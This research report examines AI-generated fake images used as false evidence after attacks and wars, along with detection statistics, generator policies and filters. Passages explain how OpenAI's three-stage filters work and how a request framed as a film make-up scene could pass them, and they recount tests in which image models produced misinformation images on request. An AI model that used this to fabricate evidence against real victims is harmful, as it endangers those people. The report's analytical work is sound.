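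Unlike most forgers, whoever made this image needed viewers to notice the mistake. Image models are known for adding extra limbs, so a viewer who spots one and concludes that the picture is fake has accepted half of the accusation. If the picture had carried a watermark, a detector would have shown that AI was involved, and the people sharing it could have cited that result. Only the original photograph shows that the man was real and that the extra limb was added later.

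Real pictures can also contain things that look like AI errors. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online for food when accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the embroidered text on his blanket was garbled. Garbled lettering was a useful clue in the Bondi picture, but Alimardani and Rigot point out that mass-produced textiles often carry misspelled English as decoration.

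During the Iran war, the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March 2026. A user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and said that the pictures were "very likely all AI-generated". The heatmaps looked like laboratory results, although most of the people who shared them could not have said what the colours measured. The photographs were authentic, and the Guardian and the Telegraph were among the outlets that published them, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI content detection is being weaponized in the Iran war*.

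### Redrawing events that really happened

On 24 January 2026, federal officers in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. Bystanders filmed the shooting, and somebody used AI to "enhance" an extremely blurry still from the footage. The result looked sharp and seemed to show an officer pointing a gun at Pretti's head. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, explains that the software had invented detail where the original was indistinct. In the altered image, one officer had no head, and Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) notes a leg that blended into a gun on the ground.

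*The Viral Blur* (2026), an article on an AI news site, puts the picture's views at more than nine million across several platforms. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported that Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor in late January while condemning the killing. His office later expressed regret and said that staff hadn't realised it was altered. The American news channel MS NOW had also shown the image on air, and later replaced a YouTube thumbnail with an editor's note, according to Particle.news' *AI-Manipulated Alex Pretti Image Reaches Senate as MS NOW Edits Coverage*.

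Other people used AI-manipulated imagery for the opposite purpose. Briceño (2026), writing for PolitiFact, found social media users sharing it as a picture of Pretti holding a gun. Whether he had been holding one mattered a great deal to the argument over the shooting, but a sharpened version of a blurred frame could not settle it, because any clear object in his hand was an estimate generated by the software. The person who first enhanced the still may have only wanted a better view. "Make this clearer" is an ordinary request, and to refuse it, a model would have to recognise that the blurred figures were part of a disputed killing.

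A watermark check can mislead viewers about authentic photographs that have been enhanced with AI. During the Iran war, newsrooms published a photograph of a kneeling American pilot facing a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The picture showed the pilot with four fingers on each hand, and fact-checkers at Agence France-Presse found SynthID, Google's AI watermark, in the file. The agency's report, carried by Al-Monitor (2026), presents the picture as an authentic image enhanced with AI. A viewer who learned only that Google's AI had been involved might well have decided that no pilot came down in Kuwait.

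Fully AI-generated pictures of real events can do the same harm to the record. In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed protesters in a crackdown that few people dared to film. Contacts in Shiraz sent Witness photographs of blood on a pavement, framed to show only the ground because raising the phone might have drawn attention. In April Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator, posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed those killings. BBC Verify and Full Fact exposed it. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the Iranian government could point to a discredited fake to dismiss genuine evidence. Their argument is a warning, since they don't cite an official who used this picture.

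During the Paris riots of 17 October 2026, a consultant for the French news channel BFMTV said on air that he had just read a police message about an elderly couple whom attackers had robbed and left nearly naked. By the next day, an X account was presenting a fake picture of the couple as a photograph of police helping them. Lead Stories found a SynthID watermark in it, and OpenAI's own checking tool confirmed that the company's software had made the image. Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026), published on the same day as the Lead Stories check, also relied on SynthID, and the tools worked quickly in both cases.

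### Patterns across the cases

| Picture | Was AI use established? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza patient with a third leg, April 2024 | No, sources disagree | Original photograph |
| Smiling Secret Service agents, July 2024 | No | Original photograph |
| Gazans "crying on demand", May 2025 | Probably, from detectors and visible faults | Extra limbs |
| "Unmasked" ICE officer, January 2026 | Yes | Source video, in which he is masked |
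| Shooting of Alex Pretti, January 2026 | Yes | Source video and a headless officer |
| Military equipment in an Isfahan school, February 2026 | Yes | Visible Gemini mark and the school's rebuttal |
| Schoolbag from Minab, February 2026 | Yes | SynthID |
| Minab funeral, March 2026 | Yes | Repeated faces, press photographs and the poster's admission |
| Guards in a school courtyard (video), March 2026 | Yes | Prewar photograph |
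| "Samantha Hyde", September 2026 | No | Suspect's real name |
| Robbed couple in Paris, October 2026 | Yes | SynthID and OpenAI's checker |

Genuine pictures or independent facts helped expose eight of these eleven fakes, while a watermark or visible mark helped expose three. This comparison is slightly biased against watermarks, because three of the cases date from before the public could use Gemini to check for SynthID. Even so, a mark was seldom the only way to identify the fake.

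Visible watermarks did little to stop people sharing fake images. The Isfahan picture and images of American soldiers supposedly captured by Iran both circulated with Gemini's watermark on them, according to *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026). Perhaps the people who shared them didn't notice the small logo in the corner, didn't know what it meant, or didn't care.

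Forgers seem to use image models either to invent a picture where no good one exists or to alter a real one that is inconvenient. The invented pictures show things like the face behind a mask, a street that nobody could safely film, or a robbery known only from a police message. The alterations, such as those to the agents' expressions, the Gaza patient's leg and the bandage on the Bondi survivor's head, are easier to refute because they can be compared with the originals. The Minab fakes fit neither description well, since real photographs of the school and the graves were available and the forgers apparently wanted something more affecting.

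Many of those who shared these pictures had a public position to protect, including an embassy, a senator, two MPs and a television channel. Newsrooms also published fakes that came from a supplier. *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) reports that DW was among the international outlets that had published AI-generated pictures of Iran, and that journalists found many examples in the material of one photo agency, SalamPix. Some of these institutions corrected themselves, which the anonymous accounts that used the Gaza or Hyde pictures had much less reason to do.

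### Why these cases are not typical

The fakes listed here are ones that many people saw and somebody identified, and both conditions bias the list. Fact-checkers focus on posts that are already spreading, so the known cases make fabricated evidence look more influential than it usually is. Most false pictures probably reach very few people. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* found that even during the Iran war, posts flagged as AI-generated were a small part of the disputed material on X.

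Detected fakes may make forgers look clumsier than they are, because images with obvious errors, such as a headless officer or a man with three legs, are easy to write about. A competent edit of an obscure photograph may never reach a fact-checker if the original is not online and nobody famous shares it, and the victim may be the only person who knows it is false.

The same bias affects any attempt to say which tools forgers prefer. Google's products appear often among the confirmed cases, partly because anyone can check for SynthID. A picture from an open-weight model usually can't be confirmed this way, so a checker can say only that it looks AI-generated. Google's share of the confirmed cases could therefore be high even if most forgers used something else.

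## How common these images are: fact-checks and Community Notes

Counts are a better guide than individual cases to how common fabricated evidence is. Researchers have counted AI images in large collections of the notes X users attach to misleading posts and of articles by professional fact-checkers. The share of AI images has risen in both but is still a minority, and on X, real pictures with false captions remain far more common.

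### What X's users flag

Community Notes is X's system of volunteer fact-checking. A volunteer writes a note explaining why a post is misleading, and others rate it. X shows the note under the post only if people with differing views find it helpful. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) used these notes to build a dataset called CONVEX. They took the 1.8 million notes from January 2021 to January 2026 that called a post misleading, and kept those containing words such as "photo" or "footage". They then fetched the posts they could still access, which produced 66,135 image entries and 86,131 video entries.

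An entry is one note paired with one post, so a post with two notes can count twice. The collection also includes notes that other volunteers never endorsed, so an entry shows only that someone objected to a post, not that the post was false.

The researchers sorted the entries into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated. A program searched each note for phrases such as "reused photo" or "AI-generated", and Gemma 3, a Google model that handles text and pictures, classified each entry from the post, the picture and the note. When the two results differed, Gemma classified the entry again with the keyword result added, and the researchers used the majority label from the three results. They then checked 600 entries by hand. For images, they agreed with 91% of the AI-generated labels, 95% of the edited labels and 92% of the miscaptioned ones.

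Among the image entries, 60.2% were miscaptioned, 23.3% edited and 16.3% AI-generated. Among the videos, 75.6% were miscaptioned and 12.8% AI-generated. Because of labelling errors, the true share of AI images could be higher or lower than 16.3%. If the hand check is representative, correctly labelled AI images make up about 15% of the image entries. If every image wrongly labelled as miscaptioned or edited was AI-generated, the true share would be nearly 21%.

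The labels also depend heavily on what the volunteers wrote. If a volunteer mistook a genuine photograph for an AI image, as people did with Erfan Kouchari's pictures of Tehran, the photograph could be mislabeled. Grok accounts for nearly half of the mentions of particular AI systems in notes on images. Some notes link to Grok's replies as evidence that a picture is synthetic, which is worrying because Grok made mistakes about the Bondi and Minab pictures.

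These shares give a rough upper limit on what generator safeguards could achieve. Even if image generators refused every such request, the miscaptioned 60% would remain. The limit is probably somewhat higher than 16%, because "edited" covers any digital alteration and people now use image models for that too. The Bondi hospital picture with the bandage removed could have gone into either category.

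The 16.3% is also an average over five years in which AI images became much more common. Chrysidis and colleagues counted 1,524 AI-generated images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025, while the number of edited images stayed fairly stable. Increases often coincided with the public release of a new tool, such as OpenAI's free image generation in April 2025 or, more recently, Google's Nano Banana Pro. Timing alone can't show that the releases caused the increases.

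### Whether AI images spread further

To compare how much attention each category attracts, Chrysidis and colleagues added up every post's reposts, likes and replies. They called a post viral if its total put it in the top 1% for that month, treating images and videos separately. For each category they then calculated a "virality share":

virality share = (category's share of viral posts in a month) ÷ (category's share of all noted posts in that month)

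A value of 1 means a category is as common among viral posts as among noted posts generally. AI images averaged 1.56, edited images 1.02 and miscaptioned images 0.91. Multiplying AI images' 16.3% share by 1.56 gives 25.4%, which suggests roughly a quarter of the most viral noted images were AI-generated.

That estimate is rough because 1.56 is an average of monthly ratios, while 16.3% describes the whole collection. The same calculation gives 23.8% for edited images and 54.8% for miscaptioned ones, so the three results add up to 104%. The monthly samples are also small, since CONVEX contains at most about 2,000 image entries a month since May 2023, which puts about 20 posts in the top 1%. If AI made no difference, about three of those 20 would be AI-generated, and two more would produce a virality share of 1.5. However, the ratio was above 1 in most months, so luck is unlikely to explain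 the whole pattern.

An earlier study of Community Notes, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025), found a smaller difference. It examined 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025, all with notes that raters had found helpful. After adjusting for factors such as topic and the poster's number of followers, it found that AI-generated posts received 16% more reposts and 19% more likes than other misleading posts. Only 7.3% of the posts involved AI, but many had no image. Among posts with images, the share works out at about 9%. The study ended before the large increase in 2025.

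Attention is a poor measure of belief in both studies. A language model used by Drolsbach and colleagues to rate how believable each post was gave the lowest rating to 77% of the AI-generated posts and 62% of the others. AI posts were also nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment, and posts with low believability tended to get more likes. In CONVEX, AI images attracted likes more than reposts and replies, while miscaptioned pictures provoked more discussion. Some of the extra attention may come from people enjoying an obvious fake. Averages that mix celebrity jokes with pictures like the one from Bondi are therefore weak evidence of how fabricated evidence spreads after an attack.

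Results from Reddit are more mixed. *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) studied 5,660 posts from five communities, including one devoted to deepfakes. AI images that weren't misinformation got the least engagement. Images flagged as both AI-generated and misinformation produced the longest repost chains, averaging 27 posts, compared with fewer than three for misinformation without AI. But software assigned both flags, and its judgments about misinformation matched those of human reviewers only about 80% of the time, so these figures deserve little weight.

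### How quickly volunteers respond

In CONVEX, the median time to a first note was 11.7 hours for AI images, 9.4 hours for miscaptioned images and 8.5 hours for edited ones. These are the times until someone wrote a note, which X displays later, if at all. The story that the Bondi survivor was a hoaxer spread across several platforms in under 24 hours, so a typical first note would have missed much of that period.

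For most posts with Community Notes, raters never agree on whether any of the notes is helpful. They reached agreement on at least one note for 30.5% of posts with AI images, 28.4% of those with miscaptioned images and 30.4% of those with edited images. Sometimes they agreed that the note was unhelpful. Chrysidis and colleagues emphasise that raters agree more readily about AI-generated material once somebody has flagged it. The difference is clear for videos, where the rate was 36.2% for AI and about 30% for the other categories, but it is tiny for images.

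### Detectors on pictures that people really posted

Volunteers often cite AI tools, so Chrysidis and colleagues tested how well such tools work. They used 10,866 AI-generated images from CONVEX and an equal number of miscaptioned ones, which served as the real photographs. The systems they tested included three specialised AI-image detectors (SPAI, RINE and B-Free) and three general models that can interpret pictures.

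| System | AI images caught | Real images wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 41% | 25% | 58% |
| RINE | 53% | 31% | 61% |
| B-Free | 53% | 28% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70% | 31% | 70% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52% | 21% | 66% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55% | 15% | 70% |

Random guessing would have been right half the time. Gemma identified the most AI images, but it had also helped assign the labels, which may inflate its score.

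All the systems did worse on newer images. RINE detected 75% of AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, while B-Free fell from 71% to 42% and Gemma from 82% to 62%. The share of real photographs wrongly flagged as AI-generated hardly changed. By late 2025, around the time of the Bondi attack, RINE's overall accuracy was 54%. All six systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

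These tools would be less reliable in everyday use than the table suggests, because half of the test images were AI-generated. In CONVEX, the proportion is roughly one in six. At that rate, only about 42% of the images labelled "AI" by GPT-5-mini, which raised the fewest false alarms, would actually be AI-generated. Someone who ran genuine photographs of an attack through such a tool would soon find one labelled as fake.

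### What Full Fact's checks add

Professional fact-checks usually explain their evidence at more length than Community Notes, so it is easier to see how the fact-checkers judged whether AI was involved. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues searched Full Fact's website for articles from January 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, and ended up with 46 about images and 66 about videos. The fact-checkers were unequivocal about AI's involvement in 33 of these 112 cases and "almost certain" in 13 more. In the rest, they used weaker words such as "likely" or "possible", or didn't assess the question. The 24% of Full Fact's output attributed to AI therefore includes many suspected cases.

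Watermarks or written disclaimers appeared in 36 cases, and the researchers considered them the strongest evidence available. Eighteen were Google marks, of which 13 were readable only through SynthID and five were visible logos. Grok's mark appeared four times, and the mark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, appeared three times. Eight items had a disclaimer or a username that didn't identify the tool.

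In 23 of the 36 cases, an attentive viewer could have seen a sign without special software, yet the posts still spread far enough for Full Fact to check them. The hidden watermark, SynthID, helped fact-checkers in 13 of the 112 cases (12%). They relied much more often on visible glitches (68 cases) and contradictions with verified facts (63). SynthID's share has probably grown since, because OpenAI adopted it after the study period ended.

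The researchers also judged whether each item could do harm, which they defined as a verifiable injury to someone's interests. A false belief or a moment of anger didn't count. Their test has three parts:

1. Would someone who believed the claim have a substantially false understanding of what happened?
2. Do enough people believe it to bring about a particular kind of harm?
3. Do those people have the ability and the motivation to act on it?

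Earlier research must also show that similar claims have caused similar harm. AI pictures of a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon, England, failed the first step because witness accounts suggested that the pictures roughly matched what had happened. An AI video of Hurricane Melissa failed the third step because, although many people believed it, most of them lived outside the storm's path and had no decision to make about it.

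By this test, 46 of the 112 items had a substantive potential for harm. More than half of the items with at least a million views were among the other 66. The test still requires a lot of judgment. The researchers reviewed one another's findings for consistency after doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, in an independent study of the method, warned that users could reach inconsistent results.

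The researchers thought only the Bondi make-up picture could have directly triggered sustained abuse of a particular person, serious enough to damage his health. They found no evidence that it had, and Ostrovsky later testified to the royal commission about the whole campaign of abuse, not just this picture.

Fifteen of the 112 items concerned accidents, disasters or emergencies, and 20 concerned violent unrest, conflict or war. Most items had more than one topic, so these counts may overlap, and together they cover between 20 and 35 items. Many of those were not fabricated evidence of the kind seen after Bondi. One picture, for example, showed a supercar that had supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires undamaged, and was not used to accuse anyone.

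### Monthly counts from Europe

Every month, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, asks its member fact-checkers how many of their articles dealt with AI-generated or AI-manipulated content. The share was 16% in December 2025, the month of the Bondi attack, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026). It reached 20% in January 2026 and again in March, the first full month of the Iran war.

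EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) reports that, of 1,690 fact-checking articles in March, 338 involved AI and 665 were about the war. It doesn't give the number that were both. Even if all 338 AI articles had been about the war, they would have made up only about half of the war-related articles, and the real share was lower because some of them concerned Hungary's election.

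The AI share can also rise for reasons unrelated to violence. It rose four percentage points to 15% in June 2026, and EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to a craze for AI videos of football fans, many of them sexualised. The same report mentions doctored "proof" that Ukraine had staged attacks, but gives no separate count of these fakes.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Share involving AI |
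|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Noted images on X | 2021 to January 2026 | 16.3% |
| Drolsbach and colleagues | Posts on X with helpful notes, including text | 2023 to January 2025 | 7.3% |
| Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues | Full Fact's articles | January 2025 to March 2026 | 24%, including suspected AI |
| EDMO | Articles by 34 European fact-checkers | March 2026 | 20% |
| EDMO | Articles by 32 European fact-checkers | June 2026 | 15% |

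### What nobody has counted

None of these percentages is a share of everything people post. CONVEX covers only posts on X that a volunteer objected to and that were still accessible when the researchers collected them. It omits fakes that the platform or the user had already deleted, and anything that circulated only on Telegram, where some of the Bondi story spread. Full Fact's staff give extra weight to claims on Meta's platforms, and they don't publish every investigation that ends without a clear answer.

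Undetected fakes make the AI share look too low. But fact-checkers may favour AI fakes because they make good teaching examples, which would make the share look too high. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

There also appears to be no dataset of AI images made specifically as false evidence about attacks and disasters. Researchers have collected social media pictures from particular events, but the collections Chrysidis and colleagues cite date from 2015 to 2018, before today's image models. The quickest remedy would be to go through the nearly 11,000 AI-generated images in CONVEX, which is public, mark those that concern an attack or disaster, and separate the false evidence from the jokes and illustrations. That would show how often volunteers flag such pictures. To find out how often people post them, researchers would need a random sample of all posts about an event, and the major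 platforms restrict the access needed to get one.

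## What generators' rules say about real victims, and whether the generators refuse

The makers of image models can influence only the minority of false pictures that are AI-generated, and they start with written rules. All the large companies forbid deceptive content in some form, and most of their rules protect private people as well as celebrities. Faking a picture of a bombing survivor would probably break every company's rules. Enforcement is harder, because a filter usually can't detect that the man in an uploaded photograph was shot that evening, and the requested scene may look like a still from a film. When journalists and researchers have asked popular models to illustrate false stories, the models have often produced the images.

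### What each company forbids

A model can copy a person's likeness, the features that make them recognisable, once it has enough pictures of them. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) considers models trained on many images of the same person. This requirement protected most private people until users could upload the pictures themselves, and a victim's protection now depends on what the company running the generator forbids.

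The oldest of the dated rules is Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, eleven months before Google released Nano Banana Pro. It bans harassment, as well as impersonating anyone "living or dead" in order to deceive. The harassment clause fits a crisis actor picture better, because the forger doesn't pretend to be the victim and so isn't obviously impersonating anyone. The policy also bans misinformation in general. Its examples concern health, finance and elections rather than attacks or disasters, but the ban isn't limited to them. Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the December 2024 update added no new rules and didn't change enforcement.

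OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid using anyone's photorealistic image without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The clause doesn't distinguish between famous and private people. Other clauses ban harassment, defamation and deceit. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), dated 22 July 2025, went further and prohibited editing a picture of any real person without their explicit consent. Taken literally, that would include brightening a friend's holiday photo without asking them. The November policy doesn't repeat this prohibition.

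xAI's rules now appear under the name SpaceXSI. The version that SpaceXSI (2026) put into effect on 14 August forbids defaming people or "portraying them in a false light". False light is a term from American privacy law for publicity that gives a misleading and highly offensive impression of someone. The company also forbids fabricating evidence. Together these two clauses describe a crisis actor picture more exactly than anything in Google's or OpenAI's rules. They do not ban pictures of violence as such.

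Midjourney's undated *Community Guidelines* prohibit gore, including blood and images of someone being shot or bombed. A picture of a make-up artist dabbing on fake blood would arguably break that rule even if the man in it were invented, and a moderator wouldn't need to know how the user planned to use it. The same ban would apply to a novelist who wanted to illustrate a battle. Midjourney also prohibits images meant to spread misinformation, and images of real people, "famous or otherwise", that could be used to harass or defame them.

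Black Forest Labs is a German developer that releases some of its FLUX models as open weights. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), revised on 4 August, prohibits content that "falsely represents events, things or people" in a way likely to deceive a reasonable viewer, unless the user discloses it. Misleading depictions of a real person require that person's "verified, documented, and informed consent". The definition of a deepfake in the company's *EU Developer Terms of Service* also includes false events and places. The usage policy applies to modified versions of the models too, but when people run a model on their own computers, only the licence and the law restrain them, as Wu and colleagues point out.

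Meta's terms of service, last updated on 5 May, include a general ban on misleading and fraudulent content, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta Terms of Service* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks such documents. When Meta launched its Muse Image model in July, it told reporters that the tool had protections against "violent, sexual, or defamatory imagery of real people", according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). That wording includes private individuals, but it describes what the filters should do rather than how well they work.

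### What the person in the picture can do

Most of these companies accept reports of rule-breaking images, but few have a procedure for the person depicted. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists using someone's image without their consent as misuse. Repeat offenders may lose access to Google's AI tools or their accounts, and they can appeal, but the page doesn't describe a comparable procedure for the person whose face they used.

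OpenAI's 2025 image rules included a form for refusing to be depicted, but only for public figures. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by OpenAI's head of model behaviour from the week in March 2025 when ChatGPT gained its new image generator, explains that OpenAI didn't want to judge who was "important enough" for protection, so it would offer an opt-out to anyone its models could depict. Even if private people could have used the form, it would have done little for them, because it covered people the model could draw from a text request, and few private people are among them.

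The fastest remedy is for sexual or intimate images. Since May 2026, xAI has promised in *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report, even if the person reporting has no account. Wu and colleagues note that US regulators began enforcing the Take It Down Act, a law on such images, that same month. A survivor shown in an AI-generated image having fake blood painted on his face would have to use Grok's general reporting button or a support email address, and SpaceXSI's policy sets no deadline for either.

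Reporting a picture to the company whose model made it also has limits that a deadline can't fix. The victim first has to identify the company, which is difficult without a readable mark. By then the picture has usually been copied to social media, where the company can't delete it. A report might still lead the company to close the forger's account.

Regulators have considered consent, but so far in cases about sexualised images. On 11 June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that xAI and X Corp. had broken federal privacy law by using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes with Grok without valid consent. According to insauga's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026), Dufresne asked the companies to suspend the image tool until they had proper safeguards, but they declined. "I can't force them to do it,"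 he said. Wu and colleagues add that both companies agreed to report quarterly and undergo yearly independent audits, and that the commissioner reserved judgment on whether their new safeguards worked.

The same reasoning could plausibly apply to a wounded man's selfie, which is also personal information he never agreed to have altered, but Dufresne did not rule on that. The investigation took about five months and concerned a tool that researchers thought was making more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour at one point. A regulator is unlikely to spend that much time on one false picture of a survivor.

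| Company and date of rule | Deception | Real people | Violence and harassment | Route for the person depicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2024 | Bans misinformation and deceptive impersonation | Anyone, living or dead | Bans harassment and content that facilitates violence | None set out in the policy |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Bans deceit and impersonation | Bans confusing use of anyone's likeness without consent | Bans harassment and use for violence | Report; opt-out form for public figures only (2025 page) |
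| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | Bans fabricated evidence | Bans defamatory or "false light" depictions of anyone | Bans stalking and pro-terrorist activity | Report; 48-hour removal for intimate images only |
| Meta, May and July 2026 | Bans misleading content | Says it blocks defamatory images of real people | Says it blocks violent images of real people | Report |
| Midjourney, undated | Bans misinformation | Bans harmful images of anyone, "famous or otherwise" | Bans gore, blood and harassment | Report |
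| Black Forest Labs, August 2026 | Bans deceptive depictions of events | Requires consent for misleading depictions | Bans harassment | Email |

### Why filters miss a new victim

Most of the generators' written rules cover everyone, including survivors who were unknown to the public before the attack or disaster. Software that enforces the rules by recognising famous names or faces misses those survivors.

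The request may also contain nothing suspicious. Film crews employ make-up artists who paint on blood, and students, novelists and advertisers have honest reasons to want a picture of one at work. The forger adds the false caption later, outside the company's service. Several rules, such as Google's ban on impersonation "in order to deceive", depend on the user's purpose, which a forger has no reason to state.

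OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a safety document published on 21 April, describes how one company's filters work. They act at three points:

1. Before generation, text classifiers judge the request and refuse it if it seems to break a rule.
2. A separate monitoring model then checks everything the user has supplied, including uploaded photographs.
3. Once the picture exists, the monitor examines it and can block it before the user sees it.

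OpenAI lists more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events as a risk of the new model. A crisis actor picture could still pass all three checks, because the request describes a film set, a press photograph of a bandaged man needn't be gory, and the finished picture shows make-up. In the Bondi case, ChatGPT and Claude both misidentified the finished fake as a real film or television set. A monitor that made the same mistake would be unlikely to block it. OpenAI's monitor is a different model, trained on the company's policies, and may be stricter about uploaded faces, but the document doesn't give enough detail to tell.

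The "thinking mode" of ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web while it works, which might help it detect requests that resemble the day's news. OpenAI presents web search as a way to make better-informed pictures and doesn't describe using it to recognise recent victims.

### What happened when people tested the models

*Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) reports the best-known test, by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard took 30 false claims that spread in October and November 2025, five each about health, American politics, European politics, the Middle East, major brands and Russian influence operations. It turned each claim into a short standard request and gave it to Nano Banana Pro, which produced images for all 30 on the first attempt.

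In three cases the generator added convincing details that the testers hadn't requested, including the face of a real news presenter. It also fulfilled all nine requests involving public figures such as Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Google asked to see the images and then gave no comment. When the testers asked Gemini about its safeguards, it replied that they were meant to stop it "knowingly generating" false information about matters of public interest.

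NewsGuard's published examples are mostly mock news broadcasts, documents and charts, and none shows the victim of an attack. A model that freely depicts presidents would probably also depict an unknown man in a bloodstained shirt, although the blood might trigger a filter for violent content.

Two months earlier, NewsGuard had tested Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, and obtained videos supporting 16 of 20 false claims. The two tests used different claims, and Sora 2 made video while Google's product made still pictures, so the lower rate doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were better than Google's. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

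*Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*, an article in The Verge, describes a more informal test. Journalists asked the free version of the model for scenes from the 11 September attacks and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and met "no resistance whatsoever". One image showed a second gunman at the site of the assassination, which would be fabricated evidence for a long-running American conspiracy theory. The journalists also obtained pictures of cartoon characters at the 2005 London bombings and the Tiananmen Square massacre. None of the images showed blood or gore.

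The model added period clothing, film grain and even dates that the journalists hadn't supplied, so it evidently recognised the events. A failure to recognise them therefore can't explain why it complied. For an attack that happened last night, a model without web access would have the added problem of not recognising the event.

The two tests do not show whether Google's filters failed or Google had decided to permit such pictures. The Verge reports that the Gemini app has no official list of banned content but prohibits requests for violent material and for content involving real figures such as the president. Chomnalez and Rubinson found no public policy of blocking public figures in Nano Banana Pro. Google did not immediately reply to The Verge.

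Refusals can work when a company knows in advance whom to protect. In early 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, obtained election disinformation from popular image generators in 41% of its attempts, and in 65% of its attempts with Midjourney, GZERO Media reported. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, disliked the idea of policing political speech but agreed to do some before the election. By August, according to Chomnalez and Rubinson, NewsGuard found that Midjourney blocked every request for images of Joe Biden or Donald Trump, including harmless ones. GZERO Media had received an error message when it asked for an image of the two men shaking hands.

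OpenAI's published tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0 used requests designed to produce many kinds of forbidden pictures. In the standard mode, an automated grader judged that 685 of 3,112 images broke the rules, and the filters missed 27 of these, or 3.9%. In thinking mode, a much smaller share of the images broke the rules (464 of 6,944), but the filters missed 58 of them, or 12.5%.

OpenAI's summary figures of 99.1% and 99.2% "safe output" look better because they also count every image the grader rated acceptable. OpenAI doesn't give separate results for deceptive pictures of real people. If the grader misclassified a crisis actor picture as an ordinary film scene, the picture would have counted as safe.

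There appears to be no published test of whether image generators refuse requests involving private victims of attacks. The closest is a single request by the Australian fact-checkers, who asked Gemini to remove the bandage from an image of the Bondi survivor and got the edited image.

Google has released newer models since NewsGuard's test, so it is also uncertain how the models of late 2026 would respond to its 30 claims. Some checks from 2026 concern other kinds of harm. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes tests with celebrity images in which Gemini rejected one request but then produced a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. Google declined to comment. Wu and colleagues recount that in July Google withdrew an image tool from Google Earth within a day of launching it, after misleading reconstructions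 had spread. Removing a feature is the only kind of refusal that users can't get around by rewording their requests, but it also prevents honest uses.

### Where the tests fall short

NewsGuard's sample was small, and its staff chose claims that lent themselves to pictures. Even with a random sample, fulfilling 30 out of 30 requests would not prove that the model never refused. A model that refused one such request in ten would still fulfill 30 in a row about 4% of the time (0.9^30). The result does rule out a filter that stopped most requests of this type, which reflects badly on a company whose policy already banned misinformation.

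A more serious problem is that none of these audits measured how the models treated comparable innocent requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Suppose a model refused 18 of 20 requests for false pictures of a real victim, but also refused 17 of 20 requests for a film make-up scene with an invented actor. It would then be reacting to the fake blood and hardly at all to the deception. Testers would need to report both numbers, and a safeguard for victims should be judged by the gap between them.

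The audits were also private, so they could not measure whether anyone would have shared or believed the pictures, or what a real forger would have done after a refusal. Most audits used single requests, but people often reach a final picture through several rounds of changes, so Wu and colleagues recommend testing whole editing sessions. They also want companies to publish confirmed cases of abuse and the refusal categories they have tested, with the number of attempts, so that outsiders can tell results from promises.

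Outside testing may become harder because OpenAI's current policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing." Read literally, that rule would cover an audit like NewsGuard's and give the company grounds to close the auditor's account, though OpenAI may never apply it to a newsroom.

### Designs that could protect someone unknown

A list of blocked names is the simplest kind of protection and barely affects the privacy of the people on it. Its main drawback is that it restricts satire. In 2023 Midjourney banned the artist Justin Brown over a satirical series of invented pictures of politicians cheating on their partners. Brown had never presented the pictures as real. But according to Futurism, he told an interviewer that other people had shared some of them out of context, so the worry behind the ban was reasonable.

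For victims, lists of names fail for more practical reasons. Someone would have to add each victim's name within hours, and names aren't unique, as two men called Steve Grove found after the Minneapolis shooting. A user with a photograph of the victim doesn't need to type a name.

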